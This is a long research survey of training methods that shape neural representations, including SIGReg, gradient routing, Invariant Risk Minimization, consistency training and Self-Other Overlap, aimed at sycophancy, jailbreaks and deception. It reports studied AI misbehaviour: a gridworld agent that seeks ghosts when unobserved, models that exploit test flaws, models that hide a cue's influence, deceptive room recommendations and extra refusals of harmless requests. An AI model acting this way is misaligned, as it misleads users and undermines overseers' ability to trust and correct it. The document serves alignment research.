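The average of e^(itx) over x, if known for every t, determines the distribution of x, and for a standard normal it equals e^(−t²/2). If every embedding is zero, the average is 1 for all t, and the penalty for a batch of 256 is about 105. Any other constant gives a larger penalty, whereas standard normal embeddings give a penalty of about 1, so the penalty discourages collapse.

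Balestriero and LeCun chose the Gaussian because they could prove that, under certain conditions, it minimizes the worst-case error over later tasks. In one test, a linear classifier using the embeddings correctly classified 79% of images in ImageNet, a standard set of photographs. The training loss had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with classification accuracy, so developers could choose good runs without labels. Locatello and colleagues had found no way to choose disentangled runs without labels, but classification can be accurate even when the factors are not separated.

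Training may also fail to produce the required distribution. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, searched for batches of 256 embeddings that had a low SIGReg penalty but occupied only part of a 64-dimensional space. When used as a statistical test, SIGReg accepted every batch confined to 48 dimensions and 90% of those confined to 32. Such batches vary more in some directions than in others, but with only 256 embeddings, sampling noise produces differences of similar size. Larger batches helped SIGReg detect the confinement, but testing more directions did not.

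Das and Chaudhari also found that the Gaussian requirement conflicts with the prediction loss. In an isotropic Gaussian, an embedding's length is independent of its direction. But the embeddings of different views of an ambiguous image tend to point in different directions, and shortening them reduces the prediction loss. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, a regularizer that constrained lengths and directions separately reached 81.0% accuracy. Also requiring lengths and directions to be independent lowered this to 80.0%, and SIGReg reached 78.9%, so the full Gaussian constraint was apparently too strict.

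### What the Gaussian leaves open

Even a perfectly Gaussian distribution does not give the coordinates a meaning. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) considers a world with independent, normally distributed latent variables, each of which has the same correlation ρ between two views. A linear function of these variables also has correlation ρ between views, while a purely quadratic one has only ρ². If ρ is 0.9, the quadratic function's correlation is 0.81, so distorting the variables makes prediction worse. The best representation is therefore linear, and the Gaussian constraint limits it to a rotation or reflection of the true variables.

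This is much better than the arbitrary distortions that independence alone permits, but the 45-degree rotation of size and brightness is still possible. A linear classifier can undo the rotation, but it matters to a developer who wants to remove brightness by deleting one coordinate.

Klindt and colleagues proved that, within the class of worlds they studied, the guarantee also requires the latent variables to be Gaussian. They tested this on images of a simulated two-joint arm. When they drew the joint angles from a suitable Gaussian process, a linear function of the angles explained up to 95% of the variance in the representation. On movements produced by a trained controller, which violated several of the assumptions, it explained at most 50%. Angles pose a further problem because they wrap around, so 359° is next to 0°. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) warns that a target distribution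 with the wrong geometry can force the representation to distort such variables.

Matched pairs can remove some of the remaining ambiguity. Hua, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SplitJEPA*, divide the latent variables into a block that stays the same within each pair and a block that may change. With one variable in each block, a and b, a rotated representation might have as its first coordinate:

r = a × cos θ + b × sin θ

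If two observations share a but differ in b by Δ, their values of r differ by Δ × sin θ. Requiring r to be equal for such pairs forces sin θ to be zero, so r is either a or −a. With larger blocks, the variables within each block can still mix. *DSReg* (2026) aims to recover every variable separately, up to order and sign.

The pairs supply the content that the Gaussian lacks, and together they must vary everything that the first block should exclude. In an example from Hua and colleagues, if viewpoint and lighting always change together in a fixed proportion, some other combination of the two never changes, and the model can't distinguish that combination from the content that should stay the same. To separate benefiting the user from pleasing the rater in this way, a developer would need pairs of answers that are equally beneficial but please the rater to different degrees, and someone would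 have to judge the benefit to find such pairs.

### Object slots

A latent space can also have slots, blocks of coordinates that each describe one object. For a picture of a cup and a ball, one slot would hold the cup's shape, colour and position, and another the ball's. The developer chooses the number of slots but does not label the objects.

Slots can be identifiable, up to their order and a recoding within each slot, if, for example, the image determines the objects, each pixel depends on only one object, and each pixel the learned decoder produces depends on only one slot. An object must also not consist of parts that vary independently and affect different pixels, or a cup's handle could count as a separate object. Shadows, reflections and transparent objects violate the second condition because they make a pixel depend on more than one object.

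Someone who looks at which part of an image each slot produces can remove a cup by emptying its slot. It is harder to see how this would work for values, because honesty and politeness aren't expressed in separate words of an answer.

### Anchoring a concept

A developer who decides in advance where a model will represent a concept does not have to search for it later. *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering* describes an early test with colours. A small autoencoder encoded each colour's red, green and blue values as four coordinates. Training pulled examples labelled "red" towards a fixed point and vivid colours towards a plane. The hues formed a wheel, although only red had an assigned position. However, colours have a simple natural geometry, and the experiment did not test removing a concept.

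In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) scaled every embedding z to length 1 and reserved the direction v = (1, 0, 0, 0) for red. Each example labelled red added a penalty of 1 − z·v, which is 0 when the embedding points along v, 0.5 when it is 60 degrees away and 1 at a right angle. Another term pushed all the embeddings apart.

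On average, 83 of the 96,064 training examples had the "red" label, or about 0.09%. The labels were noisy, and even pure red received the label only 8% of the time. But the 0.09% figure understates the supervision, because the examples were repeated draws from a grid of 512 colours. The four-coordinate model also used about 108 labels for vivid colours, though Fraser and Wielopolski found these unnecessary for interventions on red.

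They tried two ways of removing red. One, *suppression*, subtracts an embedding's component along v while the model runs. The model then output dark grey for red, with an error of 0.28, compared with 0.25 for always answering middle grey. Lime, cyan, purple, black, grey and white were unaffected.

*Weight ablation* permanently sets the weights into and out of the first coordinate to zero. This raised the error for red by 0.33, but also raised it for cyan by 0.34. Cyan is the opposite of red and was probably represented at the negative end of the same axis. Reserving a direction for red had not kept other concepts out of it. A developer who anchored deception and then deleted its coordinate could damage honesty in the same way.

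To prevent this, Fraser and Wielopolski trained a five-coordinate model. Extra penalties first pushed every colour away from the red axis, and the anchor then drew red back to it. Ablation removed red and left cyan intact.

These results come from the most selective of the best models among 60 runs, and ablation was noticeably less selective in some of the others. The researchers also had to adjust the penalty strengths by hand during training, and found no fixed settings that worked. They have not tested language models, where labels for abstract concepts are more subjective and information might bypass the anchored layer. The experiments show that a few labels can fix the position of one concept in a tiny model whose concepts have a clear geometry.

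### Gradient routing

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) reserves a part of the network instead of a direction. Training normally computes a gradient, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the loss. Gradient routing multiplies parts of this calculation by a mask that depends on the data. In a simplified case with two weights, a gradient of (0.3, −0.2) and a mask of (1, 0) for a biology text give a masked gradient of (0.3, 0), so only the first weight learns from that text. After training, the developer can delete the reserved part.

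Even very narrow labels affected more than the data they marked. In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed learning about the single token "California" to one coordinate. Tokens such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that coordinate. Adding a number to the coordinate made the model write about California.

In a larger model, they routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA", to a small set of neurons. Deleting these neurons at first damaged the prediction of ordinary text as much as that of biology text, so they briefly retrained the model on ordinary text. They then tried to restore the lost knowledge with two biology examples. Afterwards, the loss was still 0.182 above its original level on hazardous biology texts and 0.032 above it on ordinary text. Leaving the 20 words out of the measurement hardly changed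 this gap, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words.

Cloud and colleagues call this spread *absorption*. Once the reserved part contains useful features, it helps predict related unlabelled text, so there is less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same features. Filtering doesn't have this effect, because the model learns normally from any harmful text the filter misses.

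Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method by masking the gradients of the weights themselves. They also switched off the reserved part while training on some of the other data, so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. In one test they removed Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories. With 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens, the remaining network learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens. The proportion that leaked into the remaining network fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

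They then removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, using article labels that covered 3.7% of the text. At any given level of general performance, their model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered data. Relearning the biology took 350 training steps, compared with 50 after a standard method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model. Their method used about 5–6% more computing power. These models are far too small to test dangerous abilities directly, and Shilov and colleagues expect that a user could still supply the missing knowledge in a prompt.

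Others have applied the idea in different ways:

- *Memorization Sinks* (2025) confines memorized passages to removable neurons.
- *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) gives each labelled data set its own module, so that one model can stand in for five trained on differently filtered data.
- *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) relocates hazardous knowledge within mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. It trains removable experts on the hazardous data while that knowledge decays in the original ones.

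One experiment by Cloud and colleagues concerned goals instead of knowledge. An agent on a small grid was supposed to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. The training process could distinguish the two only under oversight, so without oversight, conventional training rewarded the agent for reaching either one. The agent could see whether oversight was present, and it learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and to seek nearby ones without it.

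Gradient routing used episodes under oversight to train one subnetwork for diamonds and another for ghosts. The agent using only the diamond subnetwork performed better than the conventionally trained agent even when oversight covered 1% of the target squares. At 5% coverage, it matched agents trained with six times as much oversight.

This shapes what a system pursues more directly than removing red or biology does, but the two goals were unusually easy to separate. Each led to a different square, and the agent could still act sensibly after losing one of them. Cloud and colleagues note that this is not true in general. But pleasing a rater and helping a user often lead to the same answer, so absorption might draw some of the model's concern for the user into the part the developer plans to delete.

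## Invariance across training environments

Gradient routing requires labels for the data whose influence it confines, whereas Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) requires only a record of where each training example came from. A feature that predicts the answer by accident often predicts it better in data from some sources than from others, and a training method can use that variation to discard the feature without anyone having to identify it.

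*Invariant Risk Minimization* (IRM; Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduces its method with the example of cows and camels. Most photographs show cows in green pastures and camels in deserts, so a network can do well by checking for a green background, but it then fails on a cow at the beach. Suppose 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on grass, and 90% in another. The link between grass and cows varies, but a cow's shape identifies it in both countries. Developers usually shuffle such data together and lose the evidence of which link is stable. IRM keeps the sources separate, as *environments*, and looks for features that have the same relation to the answer in all of them.

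### The objective and the penalty

Let Φ be the part of a network that turns an input into a representation, and w a classifier that predicts the answer from it. Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. IRM then has two levels:

minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w

subject to: in every environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower Rₑ than w

A representation of the background violates the constraint, because an image with a green background is more likely to show a cow in one country than in the other, so no single classifier is best in both. With the usual losses, the constraint means that inputs with the same representation must have the same average answer in every environment. A representation that ignores the input can also meet this requirement, so the objective has to minimize the loss as well.

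Checking the constraint exactly would mean solving a new training problem in each environment whenever Φ changed. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed an approximation, IRMv1, in which Φ outputs the prediction itself and w is a single number that multiplies it:

loss = Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w × Φ) at w = 1)²]

A slope of zero means that making all the predictions slightly stronger or weaker would not reduce the loss in that environment. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training on the pooled data, or empirical risk minimization (ERM).

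### Coloured digits

To test the method, Arjovsky and colleagues trained networks to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. They flipped 25% of the labels, then coloured each image red or green. Colour predicted the label better than shape did in training, but its correlation with the label was reversed at test time.

| Cue | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
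|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% correct | 75% correct | 75% correct |
| Colour | 80% correct | 90% correct | 10% correct |

Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%. A network given only grey images reached 73.5% and 73.0%, so IRM achieved most of the improvement in test accuracy that removing the colour would have produced.

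Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, study a simplified version in which shape, colour and label are each +1 or −1 and the loss is half the squared error, so the penalty can be calculated by hand. For a rule that predicts c × colour, the slope is c² − c × m, where m is the average product of colour and label. This average is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in the first environment and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in the second. Apart from c = 0, the slope is zero only at c = 0.6 in the first environment and only at c = 0.8 in the second, so no nonzero c makes both slopes zero. For shape, m is 0.5 in both environments, so c = 0.5 makes both slopes zero.

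The best compromise for colour, c = 0.7, has a total loss of 0.51 and a penalty of 0.0098 × λ. The shape rule has a loss of 0.75 and no penalty, so it beats this colour rule only if λ is above about 24.

### Too few environments

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that when the data are a linear function of the underlying features, the method needs more environments than there are features whose relation to the answer varies.

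For example, suppose the backgrounds of cow photographs have an average greenness of 2 and brightness of 1 in one country, and 1 and 2 in another. Camel backgrounds have the negatives of these averages, and the noise is the same everywhere. Each feature varies between the countries, but their sum averages 3 for cows in both. A classifier that uses the sum is therefore equally good in both countries and meets the constraint, although it uses no information about the animal. In a third country where both features average 2 for cows, the sum averages 4, and no other weighted sum of the two stays constant across all three countries.

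With too few environments, the rule with the lowest loss always uses some of the varying features. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect this to be the norm, because complex data such as images typically have far more varying features than developers have environments.

Their result for nonlinear data is more troubling. They construct a rule that uses only stable features on inputs typical of the training environments, and all the features on other inputs. Its penalty is close to zero, and its predictions match the ideal rule's on nearly all of the training data. In a sufficiently different environment, its predictions on almost every input match those of a rule learned by ordinary training, and they are nearly always wrong if the unstable correlations reverse strongly enough. The theorem shows that such a rule exists but doesn't show that training will find it, and training did find a better rule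 for the coloured digits.

### Errors that cancel

Kamath and colleagues found a different problem, which arises even with unlimited data. They changed the digit example so that shape was wrong 10% of the time in every environment, while colour was wrong 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. The ideal rule ignores colour and predicts 0.8 × shape. But with a very large λ, IRMv1 favours a rule that predicts 0.96 × shape when colour agrees with shape and 0.29 × shape when it disagrees.

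This rule depends on colour but incurs no penalty, because the penalty measures only whether scaling *all* the predictions up or down would help. In the first environment, the correct strengths would be 0.95 where the cues agree and 0.38 where they disagree. The rule's predictions are slightly too strong on the many images where the cues agree and much too weak on the few where they disagree, and the effects of these errors on the penalty cancel exactly. In the second environment the correct strengths are 0.93 and 0.50, and the errors cancel again. They cancel however often colour is wrong, so adding more environments of this kind doesn't raise the penalty. The full two-level objective would exclude the rule, because a better classifier exists in each environment.

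When colour was wrong 90% of the time, the loss was 0.18 for the ideal rule, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for the IRMv1 rule. All three rules gave the same yes-or-no answers, so the losses differed only because the rules had different levels of confidence in those answers. But when Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on digit images with these error rates, IRMv1 did about as well as ordinary training. Its disadvantage was clearer in networks that processed shape and colour separately.

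Limited data also cause trouble, because random variation makes even a stable relation look slightly different in each sample. When Kamath and colleagues simulated this by shifting the error rates by at most half a percentage point, strictly enforcing a zero slope left only the useless rule that always predicts zero. A moderate λ tolerates small differences, but they knew of no principled way to choose its value.

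### Comparisons with ordinary training

The choice of λ had already proved important in practice. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested whether methods like IRM beat ordinary training under the same rules. The researchers built a benchmark called DomainBed and trained 45,900 networks, using nine methods on seven image data sets. Each test used a domain, such as sketches or cartoons, that was missing from training. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy and IRM 66.0%, and no method beat ordinary training by more than one point.

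Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested IRM and ordinary training on their version of the coloured digits. Both methods scored about 52% when settings such as λ were chosen using held-out data from the training domains, where models that use colour score higher. When the settings were chosen using data from the test domain, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. According to Kamath and colleagues, the original IRM experiment had also used the test environment to choose its settings. Developers can't do this in practice, because the method is meant to prepare for environments they haven't seen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method is incomplete until it includes a way to choose its settings.

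Recent image benchmarks still do not show a clear advantage for IRM over ordinary training. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), IRM averaged 52.2% on four data sets, ordinary training 59.8%, and a newer method, SAGM, 61.9%. Ordinary training also reached 61.9% with a different network, so changing the architecture helped as much as changing the method. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) compared methods on top of a fixed, pretrained network. IRM and ordinary training were within half a point of each other on all three data sets, and the paper's own causal method did 2 to 4 points better. Both papers propose rivals to IRM and may not have tuned it as carefully as its supporters would. But Lopez-Paz, one of IRM's inventors, concedes in *Against All Likelihood* (2026) that the evidence for its superiority "was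 limited".

The underlying problem persists in larger models. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that large pretrained models often seem to succeed on such benchmarks because of contamination in their training data. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned language models on facts in which each subject area had its own sentence pattern. A 1-billion-parameter model completed 93% of the facts correctly with the usual pattern, but only 42% with a pattern from another subject. A 13-billion-parameter model completed 94% and 40% correctly.

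The best recent evidence for IRM comes from text. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) tested it on book reviews, news articles and film plots. The spurious cues were created by inserting words that depended on the label, inserting words that shared a hidden cause with the label, or selecting a biased sample. In all nine combinations of dataset and cue type, IRM outperformed ordinary training by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points when the cue was reversed. On data like the training data, where the cue still worked, IRM was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate than ordinary training.

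Another experiment used a naturally occurring correlation between gender and profession in short biographies. For each pair of professions, such as physician and nurse, the researchers resampled the data so that gender matched the stereotype 99% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, then reversed the correlation for testing. Average accuracy rose from 43% with ordinary training to 79% with IRM.

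IRM worked less well when the cue had some meaning of its own. Grunenwald and colleagues inserted "Morgan Freeman" mostly into positive film reviews and "Adam Sandler" mostly into negative ones. With ordinary training, accuracy was 87.0% when a name appeared in its usual kind of review and 57.4% when it appeared in the other kind. A strong IRM penalty brought these figures to 72.6% and 67.1%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 75.9% to 71.6%. A weaker penalty kept overall accuracy slightly above that of ordinary training, but left the model much more dependent on the names than the strong penalty did.

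All of these experiments trained only one linear layer on top of a frozen language model. Grunenwald and colleagues acknowledge that a more flexible network might satisfy the penalty without generalizing any better, the danger Rosenfeld and colleagues had described.

### Someone has to choose the environments

Unlike the image benchmarks, the text experiments used environments that Grunenwald and colleagues built so that the spurious cue would vary in strength. When they made the two environments identical, IRM did no better than ordinary training. They also cite a 2021 study in which Dranker and colleagues tested IRM on predicting whether one sentence follows from another. IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres of text, and more when the researchers built the environments around a bias they already knew about.

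In the simplified digit example, this choice determines which feature IRM keeps. Colour was wrong 20% and 10% of the time in the two training environments, while shape was wrong 25% of the time in both. If these error rates were swapped, so that shape varied and colour was stable, IRM would keep colour and discard shape, because the mathematics treats the two cues identically. The preference for shape therefore comes from the researchers' decision about which cue to vary, not from the objective.

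Dividing the data poorly can cause other problems. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that random subsets all follow the same distribution, so comparing them doesn't show which relations are stable, and that splitting the data by an arbitrary variable can create new spurious correlations and destroy the stable relation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, adds that a spurious feature will look invariant if the environments never vary it. For example, grass would look like an invariant feature of cows if every photograph of a cow, in every country, showed grass.

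Lopez-Paz quotes the philosopher Federica Russo's remark that there is no "golden recipe" for choosing environments, and considers the lack of one a central obstacle. He also discusses Robert Nozick's view that an objective fact is one that stays the same under all admissible transformations. Nozick thought people could not know in advance which transformations are admissible, and had to work this out together with the facts as science progressed. Training on a fixed data set does not allow this unless someone revises the environments.

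Some developers now construct environments deliberately. *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng, 2026) describes a method of training reasoning models that uses groups of problems built to share a logical structure, because natural data are not sorted that way. Developers make a similar decision about what should not matter when they train a model to respond alike to two prompts, or make a reward model ignore an answer's length or style.

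This is still less work than labelling every concept. A hospital could divide its scans by clinic without knowing which scanner quirk was misleading the model. The approach is most attractive when people know where a misleading relation is likely to change but can't identify it.

Preference data are a harder case, because the label is often the rater's approval. Suppose a developer treats groups of raters as environments, and only some groups can check an answer's facts. Benefit to the user would predict approval well only in those groups, while pleasing the rater would predict it in all of them, so IRM would tend to keep the feature for pleasing the rater and discard the one for benefit. To get the opposite result, the developer would need labels that record benefit instead of approval, and environments that differ in how much pleasing answers benefit the user.

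## Training a language model to process two prompts alike

Invariant Risk Minimization works only if a misleading feature varies between data sources. A developer who already knows which detail should not matter can vary it deliberately, by training the model to process a prompt the same way with and without that detail.

Researchers have mostly used this approach against sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what a user believes or wants to hear, even when the user is wrong. Sycophancy is a measurable way for a model to please the rater while serving the user badly. For example, a model may correctly answer that 2 + 2 is 4, but switch to 5 when the prompt mentions that a maths expert usually picks 5.

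### Activation Consistency Training

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, introduced Activation Consistency Training (ACT). They call the plain question the clean prompt and the question with the added cue the wrapped prompt. ACT penalizes the distance between the model's activations on the two:

loss = average over layers and positions of ‖h(wrapped) − sg(h₀(clean))‖²

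Here h is the residual stream, the list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to at each position in the text. h₀ is the residual stream of the model before this training. The stop-gradient, sg, makes training treat the clean activations as constants.

Suppose one activation is 2 on the clean prompt and 5 on the wrapped prompt, for a loss of 9. If training could change both activations, it could reduce the loss to zero by raising the clean one to 5, and the model might then give the sycophantic answer to the clean prompt too. With the clean activation fixed at 2, training can change only the wrapped one. The fixed targets also prevent collapse, because different questions have different targets.

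Irpan and colleagues first tried to match activations at every position, but training became unstable, so they matched only the longest ending the two prompts share. If the remark about the maths expert comes before the question, the shared ending is the whole question. A language model computes its activations at each position from the text up to that point, so any difference within the shared ending comes from the added remark. If the remark comes last, the shared ending can be as short as the marker that closes the prompt, which leaves much less to train on.

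Before training, the researchers checked whether matching activations would reduce sycophancy. They ran Gemma 2 2B on wrapped prompts and overwrote its activations with those from the clean prompts, a technique called activation patching. The model avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, compared with 49% without patching. Patching a single layer raised the rate to only 65%, presumably because the cue could still influence the answer through the other layers.

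After ACT, the same model avoided sycophancy 64% of the time, an improvement only about two-fifths as large as the one from patching. The patching test shows that the activations affect the answer, but penalizing the distance between the two prompts' activations doesn't guarantee that training will bring them close enough.

### Matching outputs instead

Bias-Augmented Consistency Training (BCT), which Irpan and colleagues took from Chua and colleagues, constrains only the model's output. The model answers the clean prompt, and ordinary fine-tuning then teaches it to give the same answer, word for word, to the wrapped prompt.

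Irpan and colleagues compared the methods on sycophancy and on jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request so that a model complies when it would normally refuse. The jailbreak figures below come from ClearHarm, a set of clearly harmful requests.

| Model | Sycophancy avoided: before | ACT | BCT | Jailbreaks succeeding: before | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% | 54.4% | 16.9% | 2.1% |
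| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% | 71.3% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% | 88.8% | 72.4% | 33.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% | 76.4% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% | 67.8% | 52.2% | 2.9% |

The two methods worked about equally well against sycophancy, although ACT hardly changed Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest model. BCT worked far better against jailbreaks, but it also led to more refusals of harmless requests that look harmful. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 94% of these requests before training, 88% after ACT and 76% after BCT. Using both methods together gave almost the same results as BCT alone.

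ACT was neither too hard to train nor much better than BCT, though the researchers had expected one or the other because ACT constrains the computation more directly. The two methods also worked differently inside the model. In Gemma 3 4B, BCT increased the distance between the clean and wrapped activations while making the model less sycophantic. So training can stop a cue from affecting a model's answers without making the model represent the two prompts more alike.

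Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, added two more internal targets, the activations of the MLP neurons and the attention patterns. Training on either target worked better than BCT against sycophancy. These two methods and ACT shifted the residual stream in similar directions, while BCT shifted it in a different one. The shift from the internal methods affected answers. The researchers copied one mid-layer activation from a model trained with an internal method into the original model. On questions that the trained model got right and the original got wrong by following the cue, this recovered 78% of the gain in accuracy.

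Internal matching failed to fix a problem in how the model responded over a whole conversation. Gemma 3 27B tends to produce increasingly distressed text when a user keeps rejecting its answers. BCT almost eliminated this, but all three internal methods made it worse. Gautam and colleagues suggest that matching activations on a shared stretch of prompt is poorly suited to changing behaviour that develops over many replies.

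Training against one problem also affected others. In Gemma 3 27B, BCT on jailbreaks reduced a measure of sycophancy from 1.00 to 0.42 but barely changed the jailbreak success rate (0.49 before, 0.51 after). BCT on the rejection conversations raised the jailbreak success rate to 0.87. The model had apparently learned to stay calm and keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a user who insists on something harmful. If these methods teach a disposition, it may be broader than the developer intended and wrong in other situations.

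### When the clean answer is wrong

Suppose the clean prompt asks whether a poem is good, and the wrapped prompt adds that the user wrote it. Training can correct a model that praises the poem only when told the user wrote it, but not a model that praises every poem, because that model already responds to both prompts alike.

Both methods take their targets from the model's behaviour on clean prompts, so they can only extend that behaviour, whether good or bad. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that this could make a model consistently unsafe. For their jailbreak experiments, they kept only cases in which the model refused the plain request, so they had already judged refusal to be the right answer when they selected the data.

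Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested the danger by fine-tuning open models to have particular bad habits and then applying consistency training. One group had learned to confirm users' answers to arithmetic problems, including wrong ones. ACT raised these models' rate of sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points on average, and lowered it in only 2 of 20 runs. BCT raised it by 10.0 points.

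Africa and Mani attribute the difference from Irpan's results to their starting models, which were already so sycophantic that even their answers to clean prompts often had the same fault, and training copied it. Averaged across the consistency methods they tested, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 but hardly changed in the instruction-tuned version.

Other bad habits became less common. Among models that had learned to exploit flaws in their tests instead of doing the task, ACT reduced this behaviour by 55.2 points and BCT by 48.5. Africa and Mani suspect that consistency training weakens behaviour that varies from case to case and strengthens behaviour that is stable. The sycophantic answers followed a rigid template of validation and praise, while the ways of exploiting tests differed widely. If they are right, consistency training is least suited to removing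 a coherent unwanted value. They expect deliberate deception to be coherent in this way, but did not test it.

Output matching can also hide a cue's influence without removing it. An answer to the clean prompt never mentions the cue, so BCT teaches the model not to mention it either. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that both models they tested mentioned the cue much less often after BCT on questions where the cue had changed the model's answer. This did not happen when they trained on two copies of the clean prompt instead, so the consistency objective was responsible. They argue that ACT carries the same risk, but they did not test this.

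Their alternative constrains only how often the model shows a chosen behaviour. They sample many responses to each prompt and give each response to the wrapped prompt this reward:

reward = −(p − p₀) × (T − p)

T is 1 if the response follows the cue and 0 otherwise. p is the share of responses to the wrapped prompt that give the suggested answer, and p₀ is the same share for the clean prompt. If p is 0.40 and p₀ is 0.05, a response that follows the cue gets a reward of −0.21 and one that ignores it gets +0.14. Neither reward depends on whether the response mentions the cue. On kinds of cue not used in training, this method reduced sycophancy as much as BCT in one model and more in the other. It also largely preserved how often the models mentioned the cue. It needed far fewer questions than BCT but more computing power.

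### Self-Other Overlap

ACT treats the user's opinion as an irrelevant detail. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, treated the difference between the model and another person similarly. They were inspired by neuroscience findings that people who perform extreme acts of altruism show more similar brain activity for their own distress and other people's, while people with psychopathic traits show less overlap in their responses to pain. They hope that a model that represents others as it represents itself will be less able to deceive them.

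The training pairs consist of unfinished sentences. One describes the model as planning to steal an item and having to suggest a room to itself. The other describes a man called Bob as planning to steal it and the model as having to suggest a room to Bob. The loss is the mean squared difference between the activations at the output of one attention layer:

loss = average of (A_self − A_other)²

Unlike ACT's loss, this one has no fixed target. Training can reduce it by moving the activations about Bob towards those about the model, by moving those about the model towards those about Bob, or by doing both.

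In the main test, the model shares a house with Bob, a burglar. One room holds something cheap, such as a plastic fork, and another holds something expensive, such as an espresso machine. The model and Bob both want the expensive item, but only the model knows where it is. When Bob asks, the model has to recommend a room. Naming the room with the cheap item counts as deception.

Carauleanu and colleagues also wrote two scenarios, a treasure hunt and an escape room, that differed more from the training pairs. The table gives the share of deceptive answers before and after training, averaged over five training runs.

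| Model | Burglar | Treasure hunt | Escape room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% → 17.3% | 100% → 99.7% | 98.8% → 59.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% → 9.4% | 100% → 0.0% | 98.8% → 6.6% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% → 2.7% | 99.6% → 0.0% | 100% → 0.5% |

Asking the models to be honest had almost no effect on the burglar test. Scores on a general test of conversation stayed the same for Mistral and fell by about 5% for the two larger models. The abstract of a workshop version of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* gives different figures for Mistral (95.2% before training and 15.9% after), so the starting rate seems to depend on details of the set-up.

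### Honesty or one answer pattern

These are large effects from about an hour of training, but they don't show that the models became honest. A model choosing a room for itself would choose the one with the item it wants to steal. If training makes it treat Bob's case the same way, it will name that room to Bob too. Naming the room with the coveted object is also the honest answer in the burglar test, the treasure hunt and the escape room, so a model that had learned only to do that would get a perfect score on all three.

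A better test would separate honesty from this pattern. For example, Bob might ask where the plastic fork is, while the model has a reason to send him to the room with the espresso machine. None of the paper's deception scenarios does this. Mistral's failure on the treasure hunt also suggests that it learned something narrow, although the larger models transferred what they had learned to new settings.

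The paper gives two of Mistral's answers after training as examples, and both fit the simpler explanation. In one, the model points Bob to the espresso machine and explains that the fork in the other room is a decoy. In the other, it gives much the same reason and adds that the valuable item is probably in the room where people use it most. Neither answer mentions honesty or Bob's interests. But two selected answers are weak evidence, and a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

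Carauleanu and colleagues wrote a perspective-taking test to check that the models could still tell themselves from Bob. The model finds an object in one room, Bob finds the same kind of object in another, and a game-show host asks where Bob thinks the object is. Mistral and Gemma always answered correctly, and CalmeRys did so 95.2% of the time. So the models had not completely merged themselves with Bob, or learned to name the same room whatever the question. But Bob's belief in this story is true, and the model has no reason to mislead anyone. The test therefore shows that the model can still report what Bob saw, but not how it decides what to tell him.

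It is also unclear whether greater overlap caused the change in behaviour. In Gemma, deceptive answers fell by about 90 points, but the average distance between self and other activations in the MLP layers did not change. The researchers then measured the attention layers, where the distance had fallen from 11 to 7.67. The only alternative they tested on the language models was asking them to be honest. Training on outputs with the same pairs would have been a useful comparison, since BCT matched ACT on sycophancy without bringing activations together.

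### Ignoring the other person

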